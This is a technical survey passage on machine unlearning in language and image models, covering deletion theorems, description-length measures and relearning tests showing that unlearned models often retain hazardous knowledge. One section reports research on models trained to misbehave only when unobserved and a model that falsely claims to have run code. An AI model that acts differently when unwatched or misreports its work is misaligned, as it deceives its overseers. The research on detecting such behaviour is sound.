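Radić and colleagues study forget-only unlearning, in which the procedure can use only the trained model and the forget set. Some common methods raise the model's loss on forget-set text and work in this setting or close to it. A very simple learner is enough to show why such a procedure can fail.

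Each example is a position on a line with a positive or negative label, and all the positives lie to the right of all the negatives. The learner puts its threshold at the leftmost positive example and classifies that point and everything to its right as positive. Datasets A and B have the same negatives, but A has positives at 10, 20 and 95, while B has positives at 10, 90 and 95. Training on either dataset gives a threshold of 10.

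The developer now has to delete the example at 10. Retraining without it gives a threshold of 20 for A and 90 for B. But the deletion procedure receives the same inputs in both cases, a threshold of 10 and a request to delete the example at 10, so it must produce the same output, or the same distribution of outputs if it uses randomness. No output can equal both 20 and 90, so no forget-only procedure is right for both datasets.

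An approximate match is not much easier. Suppose the developer adds a little noise to every model, so that a retrained threshold lands within 5 of its proper value 99% of the time. The regions around 20 and 90 don't overlap, so the procedure's output must miss at least one of them at least half the time, while the model retrained for that region misses it only 1% of the time. With δ = 0, the approximate definition allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so e^ε must be at least 0.5/0.01 = 50. With 1,000 datasets that share the threshold but differ in the next positive, there are 1,000 separate regions, and the procedure's output must land in at least one of them no more than 0.1% of the time. The model retrained for that region lands there 99% of the time, so e^ε must be at least 0.99/0.001 = 990.

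Radić and colleagues prove the general theorem using Rényi divergence, a related measure of how far apart two distributions are. They also require that a request to delete nothing leave the model almost unchanged. Otherwise a procedure could always output a threshold of 50, which would match its output on the retrained model but be useless.

The same problem affects more practical learners. For a standard linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin, Radić and colleagues construct pairs of datasets that give the same model. Deleting one shared example from both datasets and retraining can produce models that are arbitrarily far apart. The theorem applies only when training maps different datasets to the same or nearly the same model, so it doesn't cover a learner that stores all its data.

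### How much a deletable model has to remember

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model must keep to support forget-only deletion. Suppose a line has N = 1,000,000 positions and n = 1,000 examples, and the developer promises to honour any request to delete up to m = 100 of the examples. Their construction divides the line into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 positions and places one example at random in each block. The first 99 examples are negative and the rest positive, so ordinary training outputs the position of the 100th. That position could be any of the 1,000 in its block, so the model contains log₂(N/n) ≈ 10 bits about the data.

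Consider 100 possible requests. The first deletes the 100th example and all 99 negatives, and retraining then outputs the position of the 101st example. The second deletes the 100th and 101st examples and 98 negatives, and retraining outputs the position of the 102nd. The pattern continues to the last request, which deletes the 100th through 199th examples, and retraining outputs the position of the 200th.

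The developer doesn't know which request will arrive, so the model must already hold all 100 positions. They are independent and take m log₂(N/n) ≈ 997 bits to store. That is a hundred times as much as a model keeps after ordinary learning, and about a tenth of the information in the whole dataset. If the procedure is allowed to return the wrong threshold 5% of the time, the minimum falls only to about 918 bits.

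The contrast is even sharper for ridge regression, a standard method for predicting numerical values. Suppose a category has equally many examples labelled +1 and −1. The fitted coefficient is zero whether the category has two examples or six. Retraining without one of the +1 examples gives a negative coefficient whose size depends on how many examples remain. The original coefficient reflects the balance of labels but not their number. In a construction with 8,000 examples, the ordinary model carries no information about the data, while one that supports exact deletion must carry at least 1,585 bits.

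Compression can therefore obstruct deletion by discarding information that deletion requires. The threshold learner reproduces all 1,000 labels from one number, but it has discarded the examples in R that would set that number once F is gone. A model that stored every example separately would be easy to update. Losing this information is a different obstacle from shared structure, where the network stores F in components it also uses for R.

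The obstacle applies only if the developer no longer has the training data and needs to match the retrained model. A developer who only wants to hide the example at 10 can move the threshold to a random position, with some loss of accuracy. Radić and colleagues accept that forget-only methods can work in practice, for example when the request is benign or the standard is weaker than retrain-equivalence.

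*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a system can delete data more easily if it stores less, but it uses a different standard. The unlearned model has to withstand only an attacker who can see what the system has stored, not one who knows all the remaining data. The paper's algorithm for linear classification learns from selected examples, so many deletion requests should concern data that the system never kept. Discarding data may therefore make it easier for a developer to protect privacy but harder to imitate retraining.

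### Memory outside the model

*The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts all the memory that a system keeps for later deletions, whether in the model or elsewhere. It also sets an easier task, in which the system only has to answer whether any rule of a given kind fits the examples that remain after a deletion.

Checking whether any threshold fits the data is easy if examples are only added. The system can store the rightmost negative and the leftmost positive, which together determine every threshold that fits. Deletions make the check much harder. Suppose every even position from 2 to 1,000 holds a positive example, and the odd position just to the right of each may hold a negative. If a request deletes every positive except the one at 1,000, some threshold fits the remaining data only if position 1,001 is empty, so the answer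 reveals whether 1,001 holds a negative. If a request instead leaves only the positive at 998 and deletes any negative at 1,001, the answer reveals whether 999 holds one.

Someone could learn all 500 yes-or-no facts by working leftward in this way, starting each time from the same stored memory. The memory must therefore hold at least 500 bits, for a dataset of at most 1,000 examples. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) proved that, for thresholds in general, the required memory grows in proportion to n. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of rule, with a lower bound based on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of examples in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. They also construct a kind of rule for which a few examples are enough to reconstruct all the labels, but deletion still requires almost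 as much memory as the full dataset.

A ticketed scheme reduces the memory needed. Each person whose data the system uses keeps a small ticket and returns it with the deletion request. For thresholds, the sizes of the tickets and the central memory then grow only logarithmically with n.

The developer can also limit the number of deletions. If the data fit no rule and the system must handle only one deletion, it can store a minimal set of conflicting examples, because only removing one of those could restore a fit. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, such a set has at most d + 2 examples. With k deletions, the memory required grows roughly as d^(k−1) or d^k, which soon becomes impractical.

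These bounds apply to a whole class of rules, whatever the learner, but mainly cover exact deletion. Radić and colleagues' bounds depend on the learner and also cover approximate deletion.

### Theorems that link forgetting to damage

None of the memory bounds implies that removing F harms other knowledge. Two theorems from 2026 do, and both depend on assumptions about entanglement.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compare knowledge from pretraining with knowledge that a developer added later by fine-tuning. For added knowledge, the retain cost can be zero, because the developer can restore the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, Chew and colleagues prove a positive minimum. If the model's score on the target has to fall by γ, its score on retained knowledge falls by at least

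μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K.

K limits how quickly the target score can change as the weights move, so the weights must move at least γ/K. Moving them lowers the retained score in proportion to μ and the square of the distance. The second term allows for a small initial improvement, at a rate of at most ε₀. With γ = 2, K = 4, μ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.1, the weights must move at least 0.5, and the retained score falls by at least 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075.

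This proof assumes entanglement, through μ. Chew and colleagues assume that moving the weights in any direction harms retained knowledge. If a few weights affected only the target, a developer could change them without harming retained knowledge, μ would be zero and the bound would vanish. Real transformers do have directions that harm nothing. In many designs, a developer can double some of the weights that lead into a unit of an MLP block and halve those that lead out of it without changing the network's outputs. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and the bound conditional. The bound also covers only weights close to the original ones, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence from networks trained from scratch on filtered data.

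Their experiments do support a difference between the two kinds of knowledge. In two models that process images and text, they compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under one common unlearning method, accuracy on the invented subjects dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. The gap was smaller on average across eight methods. The researchers added the invented facts through a small set of extra trainable weights, which may have made those facts unusually easy to remove. Slow forgetting also doesn't necessarily mean heavy damage to the knowledge the model should retain. The results still suggest that benchmarks built on invented facts make unlearning look easier than it is.

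Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, prove a trade-off for diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts. They associate each concept with a region of the model's activation space, made up of the activations for prompts that produce that concept. Let κ be the share of the target's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after unlearning, and γ the average distance by which activations for other concepts may move. The theorem is

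γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where L limits how quickly the probability of producing a concept can change as the activations move. If a prompt used to produce a horse and now almost never does, its activations must have moved by at least about (1 − ε)/L. If prompts for donkeys share part of the horse region, the proof has their activations move as well.

Wang and colleagues measured the overlap, but they assumed that robust erasure must displace every activation in the target's region, including those of donkey prompts. Yet the original model draws donkeys from those prompts, so their activations must differ from those of horse prompts somewhere, perhaps in another layer. A more precise edit might use that difference. For linear erasure, the minimum damage follows from the geometry itself, but those bounds cover only linear ways of reading the activations. The last step of Wang and colleagues' proof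 also needs a regularity assumption, because κ is a share of the horse region and not of all other prompts. If the model can draw thousands of other concepts, most prompts may never produce activations in the overlap.

Wang and colleagues checked the displacement assumption by examining six methods for erasing the concept of a horse. One method, TRUST, moved the activations of horse prompts by 15.8 on average, those of neighbouring concepts by 8.8 and those of unrelated concepts by 3.1. This is evidence about current methods, but it can't establish a limit on all possible methods.

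They then tested thirteen methods on the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, with five targets. On average over the targets, no method suppressed the target in more than 90% of direct requests while preserving more than 80% of the model's original performance on neighbouring concepts. TRUST came fairly close, suppressing the target in 94% of requests and preserving 76% of neighbouring performance. STEREO, the most damaging, suppressed the target in 99.8% of direct requests but preserved only 18% of neighbouring performance. It preserved 32% when the target was castles, which had an estimated κ of 0.27, and under 2% when the target was dogs, which had an estimated κ of 0.89.

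Some of this damage has little to do with how the model stores concepts, because the retain set contained part of the target. The neighbours of "dog" included puppies and labradors, and those of "horse" included foals and mares. A model that cannot draw any dog cannot draw a labrador either. Donkeys are a fairer test for "horse" because they are a different species. The estimates of κ are also unstable. The estimate for castles rises from 0.27 to 0.77 when measured at an earlier step of image generation, and Wang and colleagues rely only on the ranking of concepts. They didn't test harmful content.

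### What carries over to language models

The results on deletion capacity, forget-only unlearning and memory all concern particular training examples. A developer could meet all their deletion standards and still have a model with a hazardous capability, if the model can also learn it from the remaining data. The two trade-off theorems are more relevant to capabilities because they concern knowledge and concepts, but their proofs assume much of the entanglement that would make removal harm the model's other abilities.

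The forget-only theorem most plausibly applies to large language models, because it doesn't require a convex loss or a particular architecture. Two different collections of text will almost never produce exactly the same weights, so the relevant version is the one for nearly identical models. Whether it limits deletion depends on how much detail these networks discard. They memorise a great deal, and the information that a deletion procedure needs may still be in the weights. Radić and colleagues leave open whether anyone could use that information for certified deletion, and they have not calculated their bounds for modern architectures.

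For the company that trained the model, the main obstacle is probably the computation that retraining takes, rather than memory. The company can keep several terabytes of text on disk, which satisfies all the memory bounds, and retrain when necessary. None of these theorems sets a minimum amount of computation for a procedure that can consult all the retained text.

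## Counting the bits that relearning must supply

An evaluator can't determine from the deletion theorems whether a particular unlearned model still holds F. Relearning tests usually count steps or tokens. These counts treat all tokens alike, although the model learns almost nothing from a token it could already predict. Code length is a better unit because it measures how improbable each example was under the model. If the weights still hold F, a few improbable examples should be enough to restore it. If they don't, the training data have to supply whatever the model can't infer from R.

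### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure based on this idea. Researchers fine-tune a model on n labelled examples and record its loss on each example just before it trains on that example. When training ends, after as many passes through the data as they like, they measure the model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The excess description length, or EDL, is

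EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the update and L_test is the final test loss, both in bits. On a graph of loss against examples, it is the area between the learning curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats a very similar area as the description length of the final model, so that a simple model is one that needs few examples to learn.

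Alice and Bob now start the protocol from the same pretrained model. Alice sends the labels one by one, and the total number of bits is the sum of the ℓᵢ. Of those bits, L_test per label encode details that even the final model can't predict. Subtracting them leaves the bits that the model has learned and can use on new examples.

Suppose each example is a question with four possible labels, so a model that guesses needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits per label. After fine-tuning on 1,000 questions, two models both reach a test loss of 0.2 bits, equivalent to giving the right label a probability of about 87%. Each started with an excess loss of 1.8 bits. In the first model, the excess stays at 1.8 bits for 5 examples and then drops to zero, so the EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. In the second, it falls steadily to zero over all 1,000 examples, so it averages 0.9 bits and the EDL is about 900 bits. Alice would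 send 209 bits for the first model and 1,100 for the second. Both totals include 200 bits that the final model still can't predict.

Donoway and colleagues call the first case elicitation, because fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had, and the second teaching, because fine-tuning adds an ability the model lacked. Accuracy before and after training can't distinguish the two, since both models began by guessing and ended up equally accurate.

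An evaluator should train both models to the same final loss before comparing their EDLs, because the number of bits means little without the improvement that goes with it. If the researchers stop training the second model after 100 examples, its EDL is about 9 bits, the same as the first model's, but its loss has fallen only from 2 bits to 1.82. The first model's loss fell ten times as much.

### Toy cases

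Donoway and colleagues illustrate the measure with several toy cases, including one with random labels. With four labels, each of 1,000 examples takes 2 bits to encode on first sight, and new examples still take 2 bits after training, so the EDL is zero. The model may memorise all 1,000 labels in later passes, but this doesn't help it predict new ones. If memorising makes it overconfident about new examples, the EDL can be negative. After memorisation, the regret that Yang and colleagues use would be about 2,000 bits, because it compares the first-pass losses with the final model's loss on the training labels. Their theorem connecting regret with the description length of the weights doesn't automatically apply to EDL, which leaves out memorisation by design.

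Isolated facts behave like random labels. If F is a list of customers' four-digit codes, training on some of the codes can't help with the others unless the weights already hold them. Deeb and Roger's test retrains a model on one part of F and tests it on another. A model that has lost the codes would show no improvement and an EDL near zero, while one that still holds them in a hidden form could improve a great deal from a few bits. A model that lacks a skill such as multiplication, however, can learn it from examples, and a large EDL indicates that the skill was absent.

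A second toy case shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose eight rules are equally plausible, and each predicts a different label for the same question. The correct label takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the rule, so later labels require no more bits. Elicitation may work this way. A pretrained model given "What is 2 + 2?" could reply "4", call it a simple addition problem or rewrite it as 2 × 2, and one example shows which kind of reply the task requires. The limit of one bit per yes-or-no label in one of the paper's propositions holds only on average. If just one of the eight rules predicts "yes", a "yes" label supplies 3 bits and identifies that rule.

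A rule that saves 2 bits per label but applies to only 1% of the test questions lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits. A model could therefore relearn a hazardous subject in full with little change in its result on a general test, so the test questions have to be about F.

A model usually learns the format of the expected answers from a few examples, so its loss drops quickly before it has learned anything about the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. This seems especially important for unlearned models that produce gibberish on the forget set. Such a model could need many bits just to recover normal sentences, which would make F look more thoroughly removed than it is.

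The last toy case is a task with many separate concepts, where the model has to see an example of each one. EDL per example rises at first, peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept (179 examples for 100 concepts), and then falls as new examples increasingly repeat familiar concepts. Donoway and colleagues take the initial rise as a sign of teaching. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start.

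### Elicitation and teaching in real models

*Bits That Count*, a companion paper on the experiments, found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example gave a model a large part of the best performance it could reach. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell almost to zero, as the toy case predicts.

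One of these experiments comes close to a controlled test of whether knowledge is already in the weights. The researchers first taught a model to multiply using operator notation, then measured how much information it needed for a target task that it would otherwise have had to learn from scratch. The first lesson reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. Because the researchers knew what the model had learned beforehand, the result is good evidence that a low count reflects earlier learning. But the model had learned a related task, not the target task, so a model that never saw F might also need few bits to learn it if R contains most of what F requires.

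*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counted trained weights instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, a tiny share of a model with billions.

### Why EDL differs from K(F|R)

K(F|R) doesn't involve a network or training, whereas EDL measures what a particular network learns from particular examples under a particular training procedure. Either quantity can be much larger than the other. A random four-digit code has a K(F|R) of about 13.3 bits, but training on such codes gives an EDL of zero because knowing some codes doesn't help predict new ones. Products of numbers in R have almost no complexity given R, but training on them can give a large EDL if the network hasn't yet learned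 to multiply.

EDL also changes with the optimiser. Donoway and colleagues give the example of cutting the learning rate to a tenth, which makes the loss fall more slowly and raises the total code length. If the first model in the worked example took 50 examples instead of 5 to lose its excess, its EDL would be 90 bits instead of 9, even with the same starting weights.

The total also depends on the order of the examples. Shuffling them does not change its expected value, but a single run gives only an estimate of that value, with a standard deviation that grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples. Evaluators should average over several runs. An attacker who puts the most informative examples first might need fewer bits than the estimate from any of those runs.

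Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a quantity closer to K(F|R). Let C(T | θ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on task T when it can use a model's weights, θ. Without the model, the length is C(T), so the information that the model contains about the task is

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ).

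They suggest using this to judge whether publishing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier. Nobody can measure C(T) for a hard task, because that would mean finding the shortest program that does it without a model. But C(T) cancels when two models are compared. The extra information in an unlearned model θᵤ, compared with a model θ₀ that never saw F, is C(T | θ₀) − C(T | θᵤ). Researchers can still only find upper bounds for both terms, so the difference is an estimate and could have the wrong sign.

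Their upper bounds can be very low. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The smaller Olmo3-7B reached at most 67.6% when adapted from its pretrained weights, and never exceeded 1.1% when adapted from random weights, however long the program.

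### How much a small update can carry

When a small update restores an ability, the ability may have been in the model already, or the update may have supplied it. Telling which depends on how much information the update could contain. Developers often fine-tune a model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters' capacity by training them on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits that no model could predict.

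On a model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight, while fine-tuning the whole model stored 3.95. Adapters on the MLP layers stored about 50% more than adapters of nearly the same size on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the smallest adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight and were still improving when training stopped.

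A typical adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. The forget set of 10,000 facts in the earlier capacity estimate contained 500,000 bits, less than 1% of that capacity. The adapter could therefore bring back every fact even if the original weights held none of them.

Pretraining does not seem to increase how much an adapter can store. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a network with random weights and let training adjust the overall scale of its outputs. The adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight, compared with 2.96 on a pretrained network with the same adjustment.

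A much smaller update allows a firmer conclusion. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion weights to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, a total of 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The required mathematics and English can't fit into 208 bits, so nearly all of the ability must have come from the starting model. Likewise, if a 208-bit update restores thousands of bits of F that R doesn't supply, the unlearned weights must have held the rest. This argument has to use the file size as the limit, because measured capacities are only lower bounds on what an adapter can hold.

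The 13 numbers were enough only with reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and training rewards the right ones. Learning from worked examples took updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to perform as well. Tan and colleagues found a related difference when they planted secrets, including random eight-digit identifiers of about 26.4 bits each, in the training data of a Qwen2.5 model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the correct answers directly, stored 23.8 of an identifier's bits when it appeared 16 times in the data. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model never produced the right number and so was never rewarded for it.

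Reinforcement learning might therefore be a useful relearning test for isolated facts. If a long random number returns when the model receives only rewards, the weights very probably still held it. Failure to recover the number is less informative, because a model that still holds a fact but suppresses it strongly enough would never produce it either.

### Comparison with a model that never saw F

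As with relearning speed, the number of bits indicates whether a developer has removed F only when compared with the number for a model that never saw F, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Both models should learn F from the same examples, with the same optimiser, until they reach the same loss.

Suppose F is a skill and the model that never saw it needs 900 bits to learn it. If the unlearned model also needs about 900, allowing for variation between runs, the test gives no sign that any of F remains. If it needs 9, nearly all of F is still there. A result of 450 suggests that part of F remains, though not necessarily half. A result of 2,000 probably means that unlearning has damaged the model or made it harder to train, which could hide whatever is left of F. It doesn't show more thorough removal, because a model can't lose more than all of F. The evaluator can check for such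 damage by training both models on an unrelated subject that is new to them and seeing whether the unlearned one is slower there too.

Training such a comparison model takes a lot of compute. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a comparison that takes less, although for hidden behaviours and not for knowledge. They trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the output, and five controls to behave well throughout. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two groups. Fine-tuning on open examples of the bad behaviour did distinguish them when the researchers updated only a limited share of the weights, usually between 3% and 10%. Neither group learned anything with too few trainable weights, while too many let the controls learn the behaviour about as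 well as the models that already had it.

Kane and colleagues also used control behaviours instead of a control model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, but a large search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5% of an adapter's weights, the false claims reached 64% of their level with the whole adapter, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero. An evaluator of unlearning could likewise compare F with a subject that the model has certainly never seen, if the two subjects were about equally hard to learn.

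## Whether unlearned models still hold the information

Deeb and Roger's test scores the unlearned model only on facts left out of the retraining, which reduces the need for a comparison model that never saw F.

### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger ran the test in 2024, mostly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Each of their four datasets had five groups of 157 multiple-choice questions, with four options per question. They first applied an unlearning method to the facts in all five groups, written as plain statements such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975". They then retrained the model on the questions and answers in four groups and tested it on the fifth. The retraining could make the model willing to answer such questions again, but it did not include the fifth group's answers.

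Three of the datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions sorted into broad subjects, and the 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity left after the researchers removed overlapping ones. For the fourth, they invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned the model on them.

They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better. The second was RMU, and the third trained the model on the wrong answers to each question. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained subjects fell by no more than 5%, and then calculated

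recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model on the fifth group after the same retraining).

On all three pretraining datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so most of the information was still in the weights. The rate slightly overstates how much was recovered because it doesn't correct for guessing. For example, if the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unlearned model has regained about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

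Deeb and Roger also applied the methods more strongly. On the historical dates, they made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25%, yet retraining still brought back most of the dates. This is evidence against entanglement as the cause of the failure. If the methods had failed because F and R share weights, they should have done better once they no longer had to protect R.

On the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. A control model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining, so these two methods seem to have removed most of what the model had learned about them. An earlier version of the paper reported that these birthdays were recovered too, but its dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays. The result changed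 when the researchers corrected the data after a reviewer asked about duplicates. Roger (2024) concludes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that tests on facts added by fine-tuning probably make unlearning look more reliable than it is, which fits what Chew and colleagues later found with invented faces and landmarks.

Deeb and Roger checked whether the test detects hidden knowledge by trying it on a model that certainly had some. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The first half, which held the birthdays, did not change during unlearning. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

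The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, relearning some facts might not expose the rest. Roger also imagines a model that reveals hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password. If such a model also resisted fine-tuning, the test would miss the information. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into parts so that learning one doesn't help with the others.

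### Wider tests in 2025 and 2026

The 88% figure describes three methods from 2024. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained models treated with a larger set of methods, including several designed to withstand retraining, and varied the training settings. For nine of these methods, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions started between 20% and 34% and rose above 60% under at least one setting. One of the methods, TAR, would have seemed successful if tested only under the setting where accuracy rose from 29.0% to 30.7%, but it failed under the others.

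Rosati and colleagues measured how well a model resists retraining, not whether its weights still hold the knowledge. The clearest evidence on the second question comes from networks small enough to retrain from scratch. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and then unlearned a tenth of the aeroplane pictures, selecting unusual ones. Accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%. When the networks were then fine-tuned on only the retained pictures, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. Networks trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%.

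The retained pictures were the same in both cases, so they can't have supplied the missing labels, and the unlearned networks must still have held those labels. When the forget set consisted of typical aeroplanes, unlearned and retrained networks behaved alike, because a network can label a typical aeroplane correctly without having memorised it.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that networks whose weights had moved further during unlearning were more likely to resist relearning. The resistant networks also tended not to be linearly connected to the original, meaning that performance dropped somewhere along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They therefore added a term to the unlearning objective that rewards distance from the original weights, and the resulting networks resisted relearning much better than those from methods that target outputs or activations. *Distance Is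 Not Enough* later showed that distance alone is a poor guide to resistance, but the earlier experiment still showed that resistance varies a lot between methods and that developers can improve it.

### Why retraining undoes so much

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on forget-set text and found the principal components of those activations, which are the directions along which they vary, ordered from most variation to least. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were smaller but more resistant to retraining.

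A simplified analysis, which treats training as approximately linear, gives the share of the change that T steps of retraining undo along component k as

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has undone 95% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it has undone only about 3%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of the MLP blocks away from their original directions. An earlier technique, CIR, removes dominant components from the gradients instead. The table gives percentage scores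 for the biology questions from WMDP.

| Model | Held-out questions after unlearning | Held-out questions after retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

The original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 65.1% on MMLU. With both additions, the unlearned model ended up close to the 25% expected from guessing and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU without CIR hardly helped, since accuracy still returned to 57.5%. The combination also did well on cybersecurity and historical dates, where accuracy after retraining was 31.6% and 30.9%, respectively.

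This is the best evidence so far that a developer can unlearn pretraining knowledge from a finished language model in a way that survives the held-out test. But Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that changes along minor components also wear away, only more slowly. They argue that retraining, however long, could not reliably rebuild those components because the gradients along them average out across examples. After what happened to TAR, that argument needs testing under a wide range of training settings. MMLU also covers dozens of subjects, so damage to the biology closest to the forget set would barely change the score.

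Rounding a model's weights to save memory can bring suppressed knowledge back without any retraining, as Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) note in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. This suggests that the unlearning update was so small that the rounding erased it.

### Silent outputs and informative activations

A model's activations can still represent a fact even when its output reveals nothing about it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem about this gap. The last step in a language model, the decoder, turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token and then turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If moving the activations in some direction raises every score by the same amount, no probability changes, so the activations can record an answer along that direction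 without affecting the output.

Let S be the sensitive content, H the activations, Z the next token and C the text so far. Let m be the average position of the activations along the chosen direction for each value of S, with random noise of variance τ² around it. Let ε measure how unevenly the decoder's scores respond to that direction. Then

I(S; H) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(m)/τ²), and I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(m).

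N(m) is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when m is normally distributed. If m is normal with variance 1, τ² is 1/15 and ε is 0.1, the activations contain at least 2 bits about S, while the output adds at most about 0.014 bits to what the preceding text reveals. The first bound depends on the body of the network and the second on the decoder, so a developer can reduce the second to zero without reducing the first.

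The basic point is sound, but the bounds reveal little about real models. If S has a fixed list of possible values, as a founding year does, the entropy power of m is zero, so the first bound is zero too. The two bounds are also hard to compare because only the second takes the text so far as given. In an ordinary network, that text determines the activations, so once it is given, the next token can't carry any further information about S, whatever the decoder does.

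The experiments show more than the theorem. Reisizadeh and colleagues used 80% of the forget set to train a new decoder for each layer of an unlearned model, then tested the decoders on the remaining 20%. On a benchmark of news articles, several unlearned models reproduced almost none of the forgotten text, but the new decoders recovered a good deal of it from the middle layers. One question was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The unlearned model answered 2004, while a decoder attached three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. This is limited evidence that the model retained the article, because the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, and a model that had never read the article might also have answered correctly.

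Their unlearning method, PARS, trains the model against such decoders. In a separate relearning test, the researchers retrained each model on a small part of the forgotten news and measured how closely its continuations of the forgotten articles matched the real text. The score for PARS rose from 0.9 to 26.8, while the next best method reached 39.5. The original model had scored 56.3. Two other methods scored higher than that, at 73.2 and 78.9, so the retraining presumably taught those models some of the text afresh instead of only restoring old knowledge.

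### When little comes back

A small recovery can also mislead. Ataee and Triantafillou examined 12 unlearning methods on four language models, and compared each model before and after unlearning on the forget set, on neighbouring material that should stay, and on general text. For each kind of text, they measured how strongly training on it would push each weight, using the average squared gradient. A large change in this measure indicates that unlearning altered how the model handles that kind of text. They sorted the unlearned models into four classes:

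- In a "no-op" model, the measure hardly changes for any kind of text.
- In a "partially localised" model, it changes more for the forget set than for neighbouring material.
- In a "collateral dominant" model, it changes at least as much for neighbouring material as for the forget set.
- In a "globally destructive" model, general text is affected about as much as the targeted subject or more.

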